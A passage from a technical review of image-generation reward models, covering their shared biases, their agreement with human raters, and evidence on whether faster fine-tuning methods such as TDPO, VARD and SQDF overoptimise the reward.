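The artifact test shows one blind spot that several scorers share, and they probably share others. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) points out that HPSv2, HPSv2.1 and PickScore all start from CLIP. If CLIP barely encodes a detail such as the number of fingers on a hand, fine-tuning may not fix that in any of them. ImageReward and HPSv3 start from other networks. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) notes that ImageReward's annotators considered prompt alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, and that its score therefore puts more weight on the match to the prompt than PickScore does. ImageReward should therefore be a more independent check than HPSv2 on a generator trained on PickScore.

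Using a different network doesn't help if the bias comes from the people who supplied the training data. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and rate how attractive each one was. They told the participants that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the real ones largely ruled out differences in image quality. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher even when told to judge only fidelity and quality, and the effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

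Mannering and colleagues then tested whether reward models had learned the same bias. They used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as attractiveness, age and nose shape, one at a time in 100 face images, which gave 16,000 images. For each reward model, they measured the correlation between the strength of an edit and the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another model based on CLIP. For ImageReward it was 0.30, the fourth strongest.

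HPSv3 uses a vision-language model instead of CLIP, yet it has the same bias. ImageReward's weaker bias may come from its instructions to annotators, which put less emphasis on personal taste. The question the annotators answered may therefore matter as much as the network when choosing a held-out reward model.

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS are in one sense correct to reward a taste that raters really have, but doing so is an error when the user wants something else. Mannering and colleagues found that generators aligned with preference models could ignore explicit requests for an unattractive face. In one example, they compared an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, with an unattractive version of that face from GPT-Image-2, a much stronger generator from 2026. All four reward models scored the older generator's image higher, despite its visible flaws.

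*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found another bias shared by HPS and ImageReward, which both generally gave their highest scores to images of White people. Optimising images for either score made pictures of people of various ethnicities converge on White subjects. A developer who trained on HPS and used ImageReward as the held-out score could have missed this change, even though the two models use different networks and data.

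Image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture, provides weaker evidence. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) used several reward models to build training data for two inpainting systems. For one system, the version trained on HPSv2 data scored well with public reward models, but GPT-4 mostly rated it below the PickScore version. For the other system, GPT-4 and the reward models agreed. The researchers suggest that HPSv2 and many other reward models share biases, though GPT-4's own biases could also explain the disagreement.

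A stricter definition of "held out" would remove some of the problem. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) excludes a measure from a comparison if the measure uses the same network as the training reward or a closely related one. Under that rule, HPSv2 would not count as held out for a generator trained on PickScore. But the rule doesn't cover biases that come from raters. A held-out score also becomes less independent if developers use it to choose settings or checkpoints, because they are then optimising it too.

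### What scores of single images miss

A reward model scores one image at a time, so even a perfect one would miss diversity collapse, as would a human rater who sees only one image. Passaro and colleagues therefore report ImageReward and PickScore but measure reward hacking with DreamSim instead of these scores. They generated 64 images per prompt and used DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, to measure the average difference between the images.

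SD3.5-M had a DreamSim diversity of 0.302 on GenEval's test prompts. Training it on GenEval to a score of 0.95 reduced diversity to 0.155 with Flow-GRPO and 0.109 with DiffusionNFT. ImageReward can stay above the base model's level while diversity falls by about half, and adding more reward models like it would not reveal the loss.

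## What human judges say

Reward models can make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence unless people agree too. Researchers collect human choices before fine-tuning to measure how well a reward model predicts preferences on ordinary images, and again afterwards to see whether people prefer the new images.

### Accuracy before fine-tuning

A reward model's accuracy is the share of image pairs in which it gives the higher score to the image a person chose. People often disagree about such pairs, so the table shows each model's accuracy on its own test set alongside a figure for humans. The numbers come from Xu et al., Kirstain et al., Wu et al. and Ma et al.

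| Reward model | Accuracy | Human figure | What the human figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1% | 65.3% | How often two annotators chose the same image |
| PickScore (2023) | 70.5% | 68.0% | How often outsiders predicted the user's choice |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 83.3% | 78.1% | How often two annotators chose the same image |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 76.9% | 76.5% | Average agreement in the dataset |

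PickScore's accuracy, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman, does not show that the model has better taste than people. Suppose 78% of people prefer the first of two images. Two people picked at random then agree only 66% of the time ($0.78^2 + 0.22^2$), while a program that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random person 78% of the time. A reward model trained on many people's choices learns something close to the majority view. Wu and colleagues also compared single annotators with the average of several, and the single annotators matched the average 85.0% of the time, slightly more often than HPSv2's 83.3%.

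Other details make these accuracies look slightly better than they are. The outsiders in the PickScore test were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. That test has only 500 pairs, so a lead of 2.5 points could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues chose HPSv2's training settings by measuring accuracy on the same test set that produced the 83.3% figure. HPSv3's annotators first had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs, which probably made them agree more than ordinary users would.

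Accuracy also depends heavily on which images the test compares. HPSv2's test set mixes images from nine generators with real photographs, and even the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, gets 76.8% there. On ImageReward's test set, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion, HPSv2 drops to 65.7% and PickScore gets 62.9%. People find close comparisons hard too. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when they compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fine-tuning relies on close comparisons, because methods such as GRPO rank images that one generator made for the same prompt. An accuracy of about 65% is therefore a better guide to a reward model's usefulness in training than the 83% that HPSv2 gets on its own test set.

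Newer general-purpose models haven't improved much on these figures. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, a vision-language model from Google, picked the preferred image in 70.3% of PickScore's test pairs, 65.6% of HPSv3's and 70.8% of those in MMRB2, a recent benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on PickScore's test pairs was less than a point from PickScore's own, though the two tests may have treated ties differently. Disagreement among people probably accounts for much of the remaining error.

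A reward model can also predict votes accurately despite having lost other abilities. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports that HPSv3 is substantially worse at understanding image content than the vision-language model Ma and colleagues built it from.

### Detail that the prompt didn't ask for

In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues describe a more specific error. They used a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generated images from both with SD3.5-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The detailed prompts produced richer images with a higher aesthetic score (6.78 against 6.56), but the CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914.

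Ba and colleagues explain this by treating CLIP's score as a ratio of amounts of information,

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}},$$

where $I(v;t)$ is the information that the image shares with the prompt, and $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the totals in each. Suppose a plain image shares 8 units with the prompt and contains 10. Leaving out $I(t)$, which is the same for both images, its score is $8/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$. A richer image that shares 9 units but contains 16 scores only $9/\sqrt{16} \approx 2.3$, although it fits the prompt better. The formula is an analogy and not a derivation, but it gives a plausible reason why a reward for matching the text could help a weak generator and make a strong one draw sparser pictures.

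The effect is much weaker for the reward models that researchers use most. PickScore fell only from 22.03 to 22.01, and HPSv2 from 0.277 to 0.276. Ba and colleagues also built a test in which an image from a detailed prompt always counts as better than the image a user chose. PickScore ranked 75% of pairs in that order, HPSv2 72% and ImageReward 58%. No one voted on the order, so these figures don't measure human preference. Generators trained on PickScore or HPSv2 have produced too much detail more often than too little, so the direction of the error depends on the reward model.

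### Votes on fine-tuned generators

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested AlignProp, with HPSv2 as the reward, in paired comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers saw two images for the same prompt and answered either "Which image quality appears better?" or "Which image is more consistent with the text?" The researchers collected 500 responses for each comparison. The table gives the share that chose AlignProp.

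| AlignProp against | Image quality (fidelity) | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

With 500 responses, chance can shift each figure by about 4 points, so AlignProp clearly won every comparison. It also raised the reward faster than the other methods, which shows that a fast method can produce images people like. The result is weaker evidence of how much better AlignProp is, because Prabhudesai and colleagues had used human evaluation to choose its truncation setting, the random number of denoising steps that the gradient passes through. This in effect fitted AlignProp to human judgement, and there is no sign that ReFL and DDPO were tuned this way.

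On unseen prompts, AlignProp's HPSv2 score was 4.6 points higher than the base model's, measured on the scale that HPSv2 was trained on. For a lead of that size, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a predicted win rate of 99%. AlignProp's actual win rate among the workers was 20 percentage points lower than that for quality and 33 points lower for matching the prompt, assuming they saw images from the same checkpoint.

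*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, from January 2024, reports the broadest human comparison of fine-tuning methods from those years. In it, researchers at Pinterest and MIT fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with ImageReward as the reward, using 1.5 million user-written prompts from DiffusionDB. They ran their own policy gradient method and four others until the reward stopped rising. One of these four, RAFT, repeatedly generates images, keeps those with the highest reward and fine-tunes on them.

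The human evaluation used 300 test prompts from DiffusionDB and 100 from PartiPrompts, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Five trained raters judged each pair of images, one from the policy gradient model and one from a competing model, both made from the same prompt and random seed. Raters preferred the policy gradient images to the base model's 80.3% of the time.

| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | ImageReward score (DiffusionDB) | Training time | Human rank |
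|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 12.1 hours | 1 |
| Reward-weighted regression | No | 0.438 | 33.8 hours | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 8.4 hours | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 6.9 hours | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.5 hours, then diverged | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (base model) | | 0.170 | | |

Human judges ranked ReFL fourth, although it had by far the highest proxy reward. They ranked reward-weighted regression second, with a proxy reward about half of DRaFT's. The researchers suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient.

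ReFL's result only weakly supports this hypothesis, because ReFL also raised the reward much more than the other methods did, and a policy gradient method that raised it as much might have done as badly. DRaFT is a better test because it reached nearly the same ImageReward score as the policy gradient method, and people still preferred the policy gradient images. But the policy gradient runs also kept training on ordinary captioned images, and the DRaFT runs didn't. When the researchers removed this training from their own method, its images became grainier and less realistic. DRaFT's lower rank could therefore come from the lack of this training rather than from the reward gradient.

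The lower ranks are also less certain than first place, because raters compared each of the other four methods only with the policy gradient method. Their order presumably reflects how often raters preferred each one to that method.

### When the reward and people disagree

Ba and colleagues found a clear reversal between reward and human preference in SD3.5-Turbo, a newer generator. They fine-tuned it with DRaFT on several rewards, including PickScore and two of their own, HP and ICT-HP. HP scores the image without the prompt. ICT-HP multiplies HP by a measure of whether the image contains what the prompt describes. Ten annotators then compared the results on 300 prompts from PartiPrompts.

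| Training reward | PickScore | Human win rate against the base model | Human win rate against the PickScore generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.03 | | |
| PickScore | 22.72 | | |
| HP | 22.23 | 70.9% | 61.7% |
| ICT-HP | 22.15 | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The generator trained on PickScore led the ICT-HP generator by 0.57 on PickScore, which predicts that people would choose it about 64% of the time, but they chose it 29% of the time. It also had the highest aesthetic score, so a developer who used aesthetic score as the held-out check would have picked the wrong generator.

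These votes don't show whether training on PickScore made the images worse than the base model's, because annotators didn't compare the two directly and the indirect estimates conflict. The Bradley–Terry formula puts the PickScore generator's win rate against the base model at 45% when the two are linked through the ICT-HP results, and at 60% when they are linked through the HP results.

In other recent studies, human preferences moved in the same direction as the reward. *Z-Reward* (2026) introduces a reward model that covers prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. In a blind evaluation on the same unseen prompts used for the validation curves, people preferred the fine-tuned generator's images overall. *RubricRL* (2025) replaces a single score with a checklist written for each prompt and marked by OpenAI's o4-mini. On 100 prompts, users picked the generator trained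 this way more often than generators trained on other rewards.

RubricRL also took two images per prompt from each trained generator and checked whether its reward matched users' preferences between them. Its reward matched most often, ahead of HPSv2's. This test is more useful than the usual accuracy test because it uses images from the trained generators.

Bhatnagar tested a reward for correctness, which people can judge more definitely. He compared one image from a Flow-GRPO generator trained on GenEval with the best of 16 images from the base model, as picked by a vision-language model. When an image had to pass both a detector similar to the training reward and a second vision-language model, the Flow-GRPO generator led by 9.3 points. Human judgments put the lead at 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. The detector had missed more of the base model's correct images than of the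 fine-tuned generator's, so it favoured the generator trained on a similar reward. The vision-language judge erred in the other direction and showed no lead.

### How the design can change the winner

The choice of checkpoint may matter most. In 2023, Xu and colleagues trained ReFL and other methods for one epoch on 20,000 samples, and people preferred ReFL to every rival and to the base model (58.8% of the time). In the 2024 study, ReFL used the same reward model but trained until the reward levelled off, and it came fourth. These results can both be correct if ReFL produces good images early and overoptimises later. *DiT-Air* (2025) reports that HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images during training with a method similar to DRaFT. The researchers therefore stopped early, and the final images had fewer distortions and matched their prompts better. A human study of such a generator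 measures both the method and its developers' judgement about when to stop.

ReFL's developers may also have run it better. In all of these comparisons of methods or rewards, the researchers who ran the test had developed the winner.

The wording of the question also affects how large a win appears. AlignProp's win rate over the base model was 29 points above an even split when raters were asked about quality, but only 16 points above when they were asked about matching the prompt. Raters in the 2024 study were told that fidelity and beauty usually matter more than matching the text, so an oversaturated picture that leaves out a requested object would do better there than on AlignProp's prompt question. Narrow questions also get more consistent answers. Two of Bhatnagar's labellers agreed on whether the picture was correct for 98 of 100 images, and o4-mini matched people on 94.8% of RubricRL's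 checks, far above the roughly 65% agreement typical for preferences between similar generators. But a reward could pass every such check and still fail to measure what people like.

The number of votes can make a study look more precise than it is. Five raters for each of 400 pairs give 2,000 votes, but raters who see the same pair tend to agree. With $n$ pairs, $m$ raters per pair and a correlation $\rho$ between two raters' votes, the study is worth about

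$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. If two raters agree 65% of the time on evenly matched generators, $\rho$ is about 0.3, and the 2,000 votes are worth roughly 900. The margin of error is then 3.3 points. Asking one rater about each of 2,000 different pairs would reduce it to 2.2 points for the same number of votes.

More pairs also allow a wider range of prompts. Xu and colleagues found that after its first round of training, RAFT was level with the base model on prompts from real users (49.9%) but behind it on a set of deliberately challenging prompts (42.3%). They suggest that RAFT and reward-weighted regression had looked better in their developers' tests because those tests used simpler or less varied prompts.

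### The missing curve

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have collected human votes at many points during one fine-tuning run of an image generator, so the most important curve, human preference against training progress or proxy reward, is missing.

The closest evidence comes from a small part of Xu and colleagues' study, in which people judged images from a model fine-tuned with RAFT after each of three rounds of training on ImageReward.

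| Generator | Win rate against the base model, user prompts | Win rate against the base model, challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT, round 1 | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, round 2 | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, round 3 | 21.0% | 26.2% |

People also preferred round 1 to round 2 in 78% of direct comparisons, and round 2 to round 3 in 83%, so human preference fell as training went on. Without the ImageReward score for each round, it is unclear whether the proxy reward was still rising, as overoptimisation requires, or whether training had broken down, as RAFT's did in the 2024 study. It is also unclear where human preference peaked, because it only fell across the three rounds.

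*DiT-Reward* (2026) trained one generator on HPSv3 and another on DiT-Reward, a reward model built from an image generator's network. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, instead of people, rated images from 18 matched checkpoints between steps 60 and 1,080. On average, the DiT-Reward generator scored higher with both judges (7.41 against 7.18 with GPT-5, and 7.02 against 6.61 with Gemini), but the HPSv3 generator scored modestly higher on matching the prompt, especially late in training. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings match people's preferences on about 70% of pairs at best, and it may share some of the reward models' biases.

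The number of votes required doesn't explain why human comparisons across checkpoints are missing. Comparing ten checkpoints with the base model on 500 prompts each would take 5,000 votes per run, or 10,000 for a fast method and a slow one together. Wu and colleagues collected 153,000 comparisons for HPSv2's test set alone.

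## Whether faster reward gains are efficiency or a wider gap

Researchers disagree about what a fast rise in reward means because nobody has plotted human votes over a whole fine-tuning run. Papers that introduce a faster method usually present its speed as an advantage. *GARDO* (2025) instead lists sample efficiency and avoiding reward hacking as competing goals. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off, in which policy gradient methods overoptimise less than reward backpropagation but need more images.

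A fast method may need fewer images to make the same improvement. It may also raise the reward faster by increasing the reward model's error, if error is easier to increase than human preference.

### Comparing methods at equal reward

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by plotting human preference against proxy reward instead of against training steps. A held-out score can stand in for human preference, though it has the weaknesses already described.

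Suppose a fast method raises the proxy reward by 2 points in 100 steps, and a slow method needs 1,000 steps for the same gain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each fine-tuned model should beat the base model 88% of the time. The table shows two hypothetical results of asking people which images they prefer.

| People's choices | Fast method's win rate | Slow method's win rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
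| Both generators do equally well | 70% | 70% | The fast method is more efficient |
| The slow method's generator does better | 60% | 70% | The fast method has a wider gap |

If both generators win 70% of the time, each has a gap of 18 points, and the fast method has saved 900 steps. If the fast method's generator wins only 60% of the time, its gap is 28 points, so some of its reward comes from extra error. People could also like the fast method's images more, which would make it both faster and closer to human preference.

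"Using data better" here means only making better use of images that the reward model has scored. Neither method collects new human labels, so training can learn about people's taste only from the reward model. A more efficient method therefore saves time and computation but doesn't learn anything more about what people like.

Comparing the two methods after the same number of steps can be misleading. Suppose people like both methods' images equally at any given reward, with the win rates of the three invented checkpoints described earlier: 65% at a gain of 1 point, 70% at 2 points and 60% at 3 points. After 500 steps, the fast method has gained 3 points and the slow one 1 point, so the slow method has the higher win rate, 65% against 60%. But the fast method had reached 70% at step 100, and a developer who stopped there would have had a 70% generator 900 steps sooner than with the slow method.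 The fast method overoptimises after fewer steps, but at the same reward as the slow one.

The equal-reward test compares methods by the gap between reward score and human preference, but it doesn't show which method can produce the best generator. A method with a wider gap at one reward level might still reach a higher peak in human preference at another level.

### More updates from the same images

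Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of speed by changing how often DDPO updates the generator. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 256 images per epoch. The original version, which they call DDPO-2, made two updates from each set of images, while DDPO-100 made 100.

DDPO-100 raised the reward faster. To check for overoptimisation, Zhang and colleagues plotted a held-out score against the training reward. This is the equal-reward test, with the held-out score standing in for human preference. The held-out score was ImageReward for training on the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore for HPSv2, and HPSv2 for PickScore. They report that DDPO-100's extra updates made overoptimisation worse, so it had a wider gap despite its better sample efficiency.

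DDPO-2 also used a higher learning rate than DDPO-100 (0.0003 against 0.0001). Both used the AdamW optimiser, for which the learning rate largely sets the size of each update. DDPO-100's updates were therefore about a third of the size, but it made 50 times as many, so it could move the weights up to 17 times as far in one epoch.

DDPO-100's updates were also noisier, because each averaged the gradients of only 128 denoising steps, compared with 6,400 for DDPO-2. Noise can push the weights in directions unrelated to the reward, which may damage the images without lowering the training score. If this explains the result, the problem came from how DDPO-100 gained its speed, and a method that gained speed by reducing noise might not have it.

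### TDPO's critic for each denoising step

Zhang and colleagues designed TDPO to improve both speed and generalisation to other rewards. DDPO gives every denoising step the finished image's score, which they suspect encourages overfitting to that score. TDPO adds a critic, a small network that predicts the final score $R$ from the noisy image at each step. The credit for step $t$ is

$$R(x_0, c) - R_\phi(x_t, c),$$

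where $R_\phi$ is the critic's prediction. For example, suppose an image ends with a score of 6.5. If the critic had predicted 6.0 before one step and 6.8 before another, the first gets a credit of 0.5 and the other gets −0.3.

The critic has only five layers because it takes its input from the reward model's image encoder. When Zhang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 but gave the critic the aesthetic predictor's encoder instead of HPSv2's, the reward rose much less.

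TDPO also makes 100 updates per epoch, but each update averages over many images at a single denoising step. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a batch is more varied than one containing all the steps of a few images, so frequent updates are less likely to cause overfitting.

TDPO raised all three training rewards faster than either tested version of DDPO. At the same training reward, it also had better held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp, including on eight animals that weren't in the training prompts. TDPO and DDPO-100 used the same learning rate and number of updates, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled.

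The reason for the improvement is less certain. In a standard policy gradient, subtracting a critic's prediction that depends only on the state before a step makes the update less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. TDPO is therefore still maximising the finished image's score, and the critic may help mainly by reducing noise.

Another experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. Some neurons in TDPO's critic are dormant, meaning they output zero for every input. Earlier reinforcement learning research found that dormant neurons limit what a network can learn and that resetting them to random weights helps. Zhang and colleagues periodically reset different groups of neurons in the critic and got nearly the opposite result.

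| Neurons reset in the critic | Effect on overoptimisation |
|---|---|
| Dormant | Worse |
| All | Worse, but by less |
| Active | Better |

TDPO-R resets the critic's active neurons every ten epochs. The paper's explanation is primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit what it learned early in training. On this account, resetting the active neurons removes that early learning, while the dormant neurons limit overfitting. If less noise were all that mattered, resetting the critic should have hurt.

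A simpler explanation is that resetting active neurons effectively shrinks TDPO-R's critic. The resets greatly increased the share of dormant neurons, and a critic with fewer working neurons can't fit the reward as closely. By contrast, resetting active neurons in the generator's LoRA layers erased what the generator had learned and nearly stopped the reward from rising.

Zhang and colleagues compared images with aesthetic scores of about 7, all made from the same random seed. AlignProp gave every animal the same painted style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". TDPO and TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs, with backgrounds that suited the animals. Matching the scores makes this fairer than comparing final checkpoints, but a few images from one seed can't show how often each method produces similar images.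 The study had no human judges.

### Other groups' tests of TDPO

Two other groups have since compared TDPO with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and their results only partly support the claim that TDPO improves both speed and generalisation.

Yan and colleagues measured how long four policy-based methods took to reach an aesthetic score of 7 on simple animal prompts, and scored the images at that point. DPOK is a policy gradient method with a KL penalty, and D3PO learns from comparisons between images. The last three columns show the same methods with AdaScope, which trains only a middle range of denoising steps.

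| Method | Hours | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) | Hours with AdaScope | ImageReward with AdaScope | Diversity with AdaScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | 9.45 | −0.47 | 0.412 | 4.37 | 0.07 | 0.604 |
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.581 | 5.16 | 1.03 | 0.672 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 0.79 | 0.623 | 6.98 | 0.81 | 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 0.89 | 0.620 | 13.5 | 0.76 | 0.665 |

Without AdaScope, TDPO was the fastest method and had by far the lowest ImageReward score and diversity. Its speed seems to have come with a wider gap, which contradicts the results of TDPO's developers. The same pattern appeared when Yan and colleagues trained on PickScore until the score reached 22. TDPO reached that score slightly sooner than DDPO (12.7 hours against 13.2), but its ImageReward score was 0.16, compared with 0.99 for DDPO.

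The other three methods don't follow this pattern. DDPO was faster than DPOK and D3PO and had a higher ImageReward score than either, though slightly less diversity.

Yan and colleagues' results also changed with the prompts. When they trained on PickScore with the more varied Pick-a-Pic prompts, TDPO beat DDPO on the training reward (22.94 against 21.79) and also on ImageReward (0.504 against 0.196), HPSv2 (0.273 against 0.212) and diversity (0.635 against 0.629). This comparison wasn't made at equal reward, but TDPO had better held-out scores even though it had reached a higher training reward. A short list of animal names may make it easier for a fast method to settle on one style.

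*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares TDPO with DDPO on 40 animal prompts, and the results are mixed. TDPO reached an aesthetic score of 6.78 after 100 epochs. DDPO trained for up to 500 epochs, and its last checkpoint before clear overoptimisation scored 6.83. Choosing that checkpoint favoured DDPO. TDPO had the higher ImageReward score (0.51 against 0.27) but lower diversity (0.39 against 0.48). The difference in ImageReward means little, because the standard deviation across three runs was 0.47 for TDPO and 1.01 for DDPO.

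All three groups found that TDPO raises reward scores faster, but they disagree about the gap between those scores and human preferences. Differences in settings could explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a single seed.

### VARD with and without a penalty

Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, combined a critic with reward gradients. VARD's critic, $V_\phi$, estimates the average final reward of the images that a noisy state could lead to. Dai and colleagues first train it on images from the base model, then use its gradient to train the generator at each of the last ten denoising steps. This works even for rewards that have no gradient, such as file size, because the critic itself is a neural network. For each noisy image $x_t$, VARD maximises

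$$V_\phi(x_t, c) - \eta\,\|x_t - x_t^0\|^2,$$

where $x_t^0$ is what the base model would have produced from the same previous state. Dai and colleagues proved that the gradient of this squared distance is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so $\eta$ works as the strength of a KL penalty.

When used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, PickScore and ImageReward, VARD raised the reward faster per image generated than ReFL and DRaFT-1 did, with or without the penalty.

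They then saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and plotted HPSv2 against the training reward. Methods without a penalty, including VARD without its own, often had much lower HPSv2 scores at high rewards, especially when trained on the aesthetic score. VARD with the penalty kept the highest HPSv2 scores. Its images also stayed closest to the base model's as the reward rose, according to FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images.

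The two versions of VARD differ only in the penalty, so comparing them shows that models can reach the same reward with different amounts of damage. The comparison also suggests that VARD's speed comes mainly from the critic and its better held-out scores mainly from the penalty. ReFL and DRaFT-1 had no penalty of this kind, so their lower HPSv2 scores aren't good evidence that VARD's critic is better for image quality.

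A stronger penalty also made the reward rise more slowly, so within VARD, slower progress was associated with less damage. This pattern did not hold across methods, because VARD with the penalty was faster than ReFL and DRaFT-1 and still had higher HPSv2 scores.

Dai and colleagues also illustrate reward hacking with images from checkpoints at step 500. Without a penalty, the generator had lost the subject of prompts such as "a painting of a pig" and drew texture-like noise. The images show a severe failure, but they compare the two versions at the same step. The version without the penalty had probably reached a higher reward by then, and an earlier checkpoint might have looked fine.

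A KL penalty made less difference on a newer generator, SD3.5-M, at nearly equal reward. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore reached a PickScore of 23.31 with the penalty and 23.41 without it. With the penalty, the ImageReward score was higher (1.28 against 1.24) and the aesthetic score was lower (5.92 against 6.15). These differences are too small and inconsistent to show which version people would prefer.

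### Faster methods with better held-out scores

AdaScope is one of the clearest cases of speed and held-out scores improving together. It roughly halved the time that TDPO, DDPO and DPOK needed to reach an aesthetic score of 7, and all three then had higher ImageReward scores and more diversity. With D3PO, diversity rose but the ImageReward score fell.

Dividing the total time by Yan and colleagues' time per batch gives the number of batches each method needed to reach the target. DDPO needed about 162 without AdaScope and about 117 with it. TDPO and DPOK also needed nearly 30% fewer batches with AdaScope, so it improved their sample efficiency as well as reducing the time per batch. D3PO needed about 9% more batches with AdaScope, so its time savings came entirely from faster batches.

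Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, found something similar with SQDF, a method that uses the reward's gradient. SQDF takes one denoising step from a stored noisy image, then predicts the finished image with a consistency model, a network that can turn noise into a clean image in one pass. It passes the reward's gradient back through that denoising step. SQDF also uses a KL penalty and a discount that gives early steps less weight, because predictions from very noisy images are unreliable.

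Removing the discount made the aesthetic score rise more slowly at first but end higher. It also caused a large drop in diversity and in how well images matched their prompts. The discount thus made early training faster and less damaging, probably because it removed misleading updates.

Kang and colleagues plotted held-out scores and diversity against the training reward for several methods. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their other scores fell sharply. DDPO reached lower aesthetic scores and still lost diversity quickly, so slower reward gains didn't prevent the loss. When HPSv2 was the reward, SQDF had the best ImageReward scores and diversity at equal reward.

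In their most direct test, every method learned from the same number of aesthetic scores. The methods fitted a second network to these scores and could use it during training. SEIKO, like SQDF, combines reward gradients with a KL penalty, but runs the gradient back through the denoising process. PPO, a policy gradient method, used the aesthetic scores directly. The table gives averages over three runs.

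| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF reached nearly the same reward from the same number of scored images, so their sample efficiency was almost equal. But their ImageReward scores differed by 2.83 points, far more than the variation between runs. PPO was the least efficient and also had a very low ImageReward score. In this experiment, a method's sample efficiency barely predicted the size of its gap.

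Other methods have improved reward and diversity together by using more computation for each update. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) introduces LOOP, a policy gradient method that samples several images for each prompt. On four animal prompts, sampling more images raised both the aesthetic reward and diversity, while PPO had the lowest diversity every time. Lee and colleagues' method, DAV, searches for high-scoring images and then trains the generator to imitate them. It reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 with an ImageReward score of 0.95, about the same as the base model's 0.90. The search evaluates many candidates for each image it keeps, so the number of epochs understates how much computation DAV uses.

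Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts from a short list of animals, and the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt. In this setup, a large fall in ImageReward probably means the generator no longer draws the requested animal well, which people would dislike too. A small difference is much weaker evidence of what people prefer, and none of these results shows what would happen with a modern generator and a reward model that takes the prompt into account.

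DiffusionNFT, which is much faster than Flow-GRPO on SD3.5-M, provides some evidence on this question. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* lists a slightly higher PickScore for DiffusionNFT than for Flow-GRPO with a penalty (23.61 against 23.31) and a clearly higher ImageReward score (1.46 against 1.28). But DiffusionNFT was trained on several rewards and Flow-GRPO only on PickScore, so the choice of rewards could explain the better result.

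### Human judges and the meaning of "faster"

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* comes closest to testing human preferences at equal reward. People preferred the policy gradient images to DRaFT's, although the two methods had nearly the same ImageReward score on DiffusionDB prompts. The held-out aesthetic score on those prompts matched this preference, rising from the base model's 5.783 to 5.918 with the policy gradient method and falling to 5.645 with DRaFT. The rewards were further apart on PartiPrompts, at 0.632 for DRaFT and 0.731 for the policy gradient method, so only the DiffusionDB comparison is close to equal reward.

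Which method was slower depends on the unit used to measure speed, so this might not mean that the slower method had the narrower gap. The image counts below are calculated from the batch sizes and the number of steps each method took to converge.

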